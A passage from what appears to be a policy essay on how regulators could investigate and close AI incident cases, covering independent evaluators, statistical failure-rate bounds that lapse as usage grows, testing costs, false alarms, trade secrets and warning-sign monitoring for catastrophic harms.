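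*The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a report by Caio Vieira Machado, George Gor and Omer Bilgin that recommends giving outsiders a legal right of access to incident data. It also describes a larger step, in which outside evaluators could inspect models and tests, contest findings and demand answers from the regulator. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI labs, with the same access as employees and a right to publish.

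The EU already has a panel of independent scientists that can alert the AI Office to a risk, but *The Law of Stop* notes that the panel cannot compel a company to give it access or make the Office act. Amodei's evaluators would see problems that outsiders would not know to ask about, but they might come to depend on the lab's goodwill, so the right to publish would matter a great deal.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI in use, describes Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to follow aviation by separating incident reporting from legal liability and creating independent investigation authorities. The NTSB examined the reasoning about the MD-11 bearing only after the crash, so finding mistakes sooner would also require random reviews of closed cases.

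Reports and reviews do not help much if nobody analyzes them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a government system for reporting harmful AI incidents, modeled partly on those in medicine and transport. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting reports does not reduce risk by itself, and that analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage.

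### Closures that lapse

A car's exposure grows over years, but use of an AI system can grow tenfold in months. A regulator could therefore attach a condition to each closure. Suppose it will accept at most one serious failure a day. The closure would then hold only while

upper bound × tasks per day ≤ 1

With 3 million clean tasks, the bound is one in a million, and the closure lapses when use passes a million tasks a day. This need not burden a company whose product is safe and well monitored, because the bound falls as clean tasks accumulate. After 30 clean days at a million tasks a day, the bound is one in 10 million, so the closure would hold until use reached 10 million tasks a day.

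A closure could also lapse when the company changes the model or gives it new powers. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts from past conversations may then fail, because people use a model differently once it can do more. An agent that could only draft payments may have a clean record, but investigators can't use that record to predict what will happen when the agent can send them.

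Successive versions often behave alike, so starting from zero with each one would waste evidence. A regulator could give old evidence less weight, for example by counting ten clean tasks by the old version as one by the new. If the old version had completed 30 million tasks without a failure, the new one would start with the equivalent of 3 million, and the upper bound on its failure rate would be one in a million on its first day. The weight of one tenth is arbitrary, and a regulator should lower it if the new version does worse than the old one on the tests from the original case.

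When a closure lapsed, the regulator would have to review the current figures and decide again, which might take an hour if the company reported them automatically. The company would not have to withdraw the product.

### Cost and false alarms

If each test cost 10 cents, 3 million tests would cost $300,000. At $1 a test, they would cost $3 million. A large company could pay this, but a small one might not be able to. The cost would fall sharply if companies could count failure-free records from real use and if the limits were looser for mild harms. Small companies also tend to have fewer users. If an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day, a company can show that it causes at most one failure a day on average by establishing an upper bound of one in 1,000 on its failure rate, which takes 3,000 tests without a failure. Its users would still face a higher risk per task, so the rules would also need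 to limit individual risk to prevent a company from using its small size to excuse a dangerous product.

Checking the results can take more work than running the tests. If an automatic checker wrongly flags one clean result in 1,000, it will produce about 3,000 false alarms in 3 million tests. At ten minutes each, a person would need 500 hours to review them. A checker with fewer false alarms might miss more real failures, so investigators need to measure both kinds of error before they rely on it.

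Strict limits would also keep investigators working on safe products. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 2 million, half the limit, would still have a 78 percent chance of failing at least once in 3 million tests and so missing the target. A regulator could instead allow a few failures in a larger sample, as it could for a large fleet of cars. That is reasonable for financial losses that the company can refund, but not for deaths.

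### Trade secrets

Companies may object that publishing usage figures would help their competitors. NHTSA made a similar argument when it withheld the Autopilot data, and withholding the data hid a serious error for almost two years. In most cases a regulator would need to publish only the number of incidents and the number of tasks, or a range for the number of tasks if the exact figure is sensitive. Everything else could stay with the regulator and its reviewers.

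OpenAI has shown that a company can publish such figures without releasing any conversations. Williams and colleagues published the real rate of the browser-as-calculator behavior next to their own inaccurate forecast. They also suggest that companies publish forecasts and results in the reports that accompany new models. That would give a regulator a baseline before any incident, although a company could choose to track only the failures that make it look good.

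### Harms too severe to count

The strongest objection to closure rules based on counts is that some failures could kill many people. If an AI system could help someone cause a mass poisoning, a regulator cannot wait for several cases and calculate a rate. Even with an upper bound of one failure in a billion tasks, a service that handles more than a billion tasks a week could still average about one failure a week.

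Investigators would then have to rely on other evidence, as they did when one Waymo car struck a child and when the FAA grounded the MD-11 after one crash. They can count warning signs of the harm, such as attempts that a safety filter blocked or that failed only because the answer was incomplete. Damage to the MD-11's lugs was one such sign. Jones and colleagues suggest that companies could monitor the highest elicitation probability in real use, to see how close a model is to giving a dangerous response before it does. If that probability rose from 0.1 to 2 percent in a month, a company could act even if no incident had been reported.

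A regulator could also impose temporary limits while a case is open, based on weaker evidence than it would need to close the case. For example, it could tell a company to make its agent ask for confirmation before every payment, which a software update can do within a day, and then take several months to decide whether the company's fix for the defect was good enough to lift the restriction.
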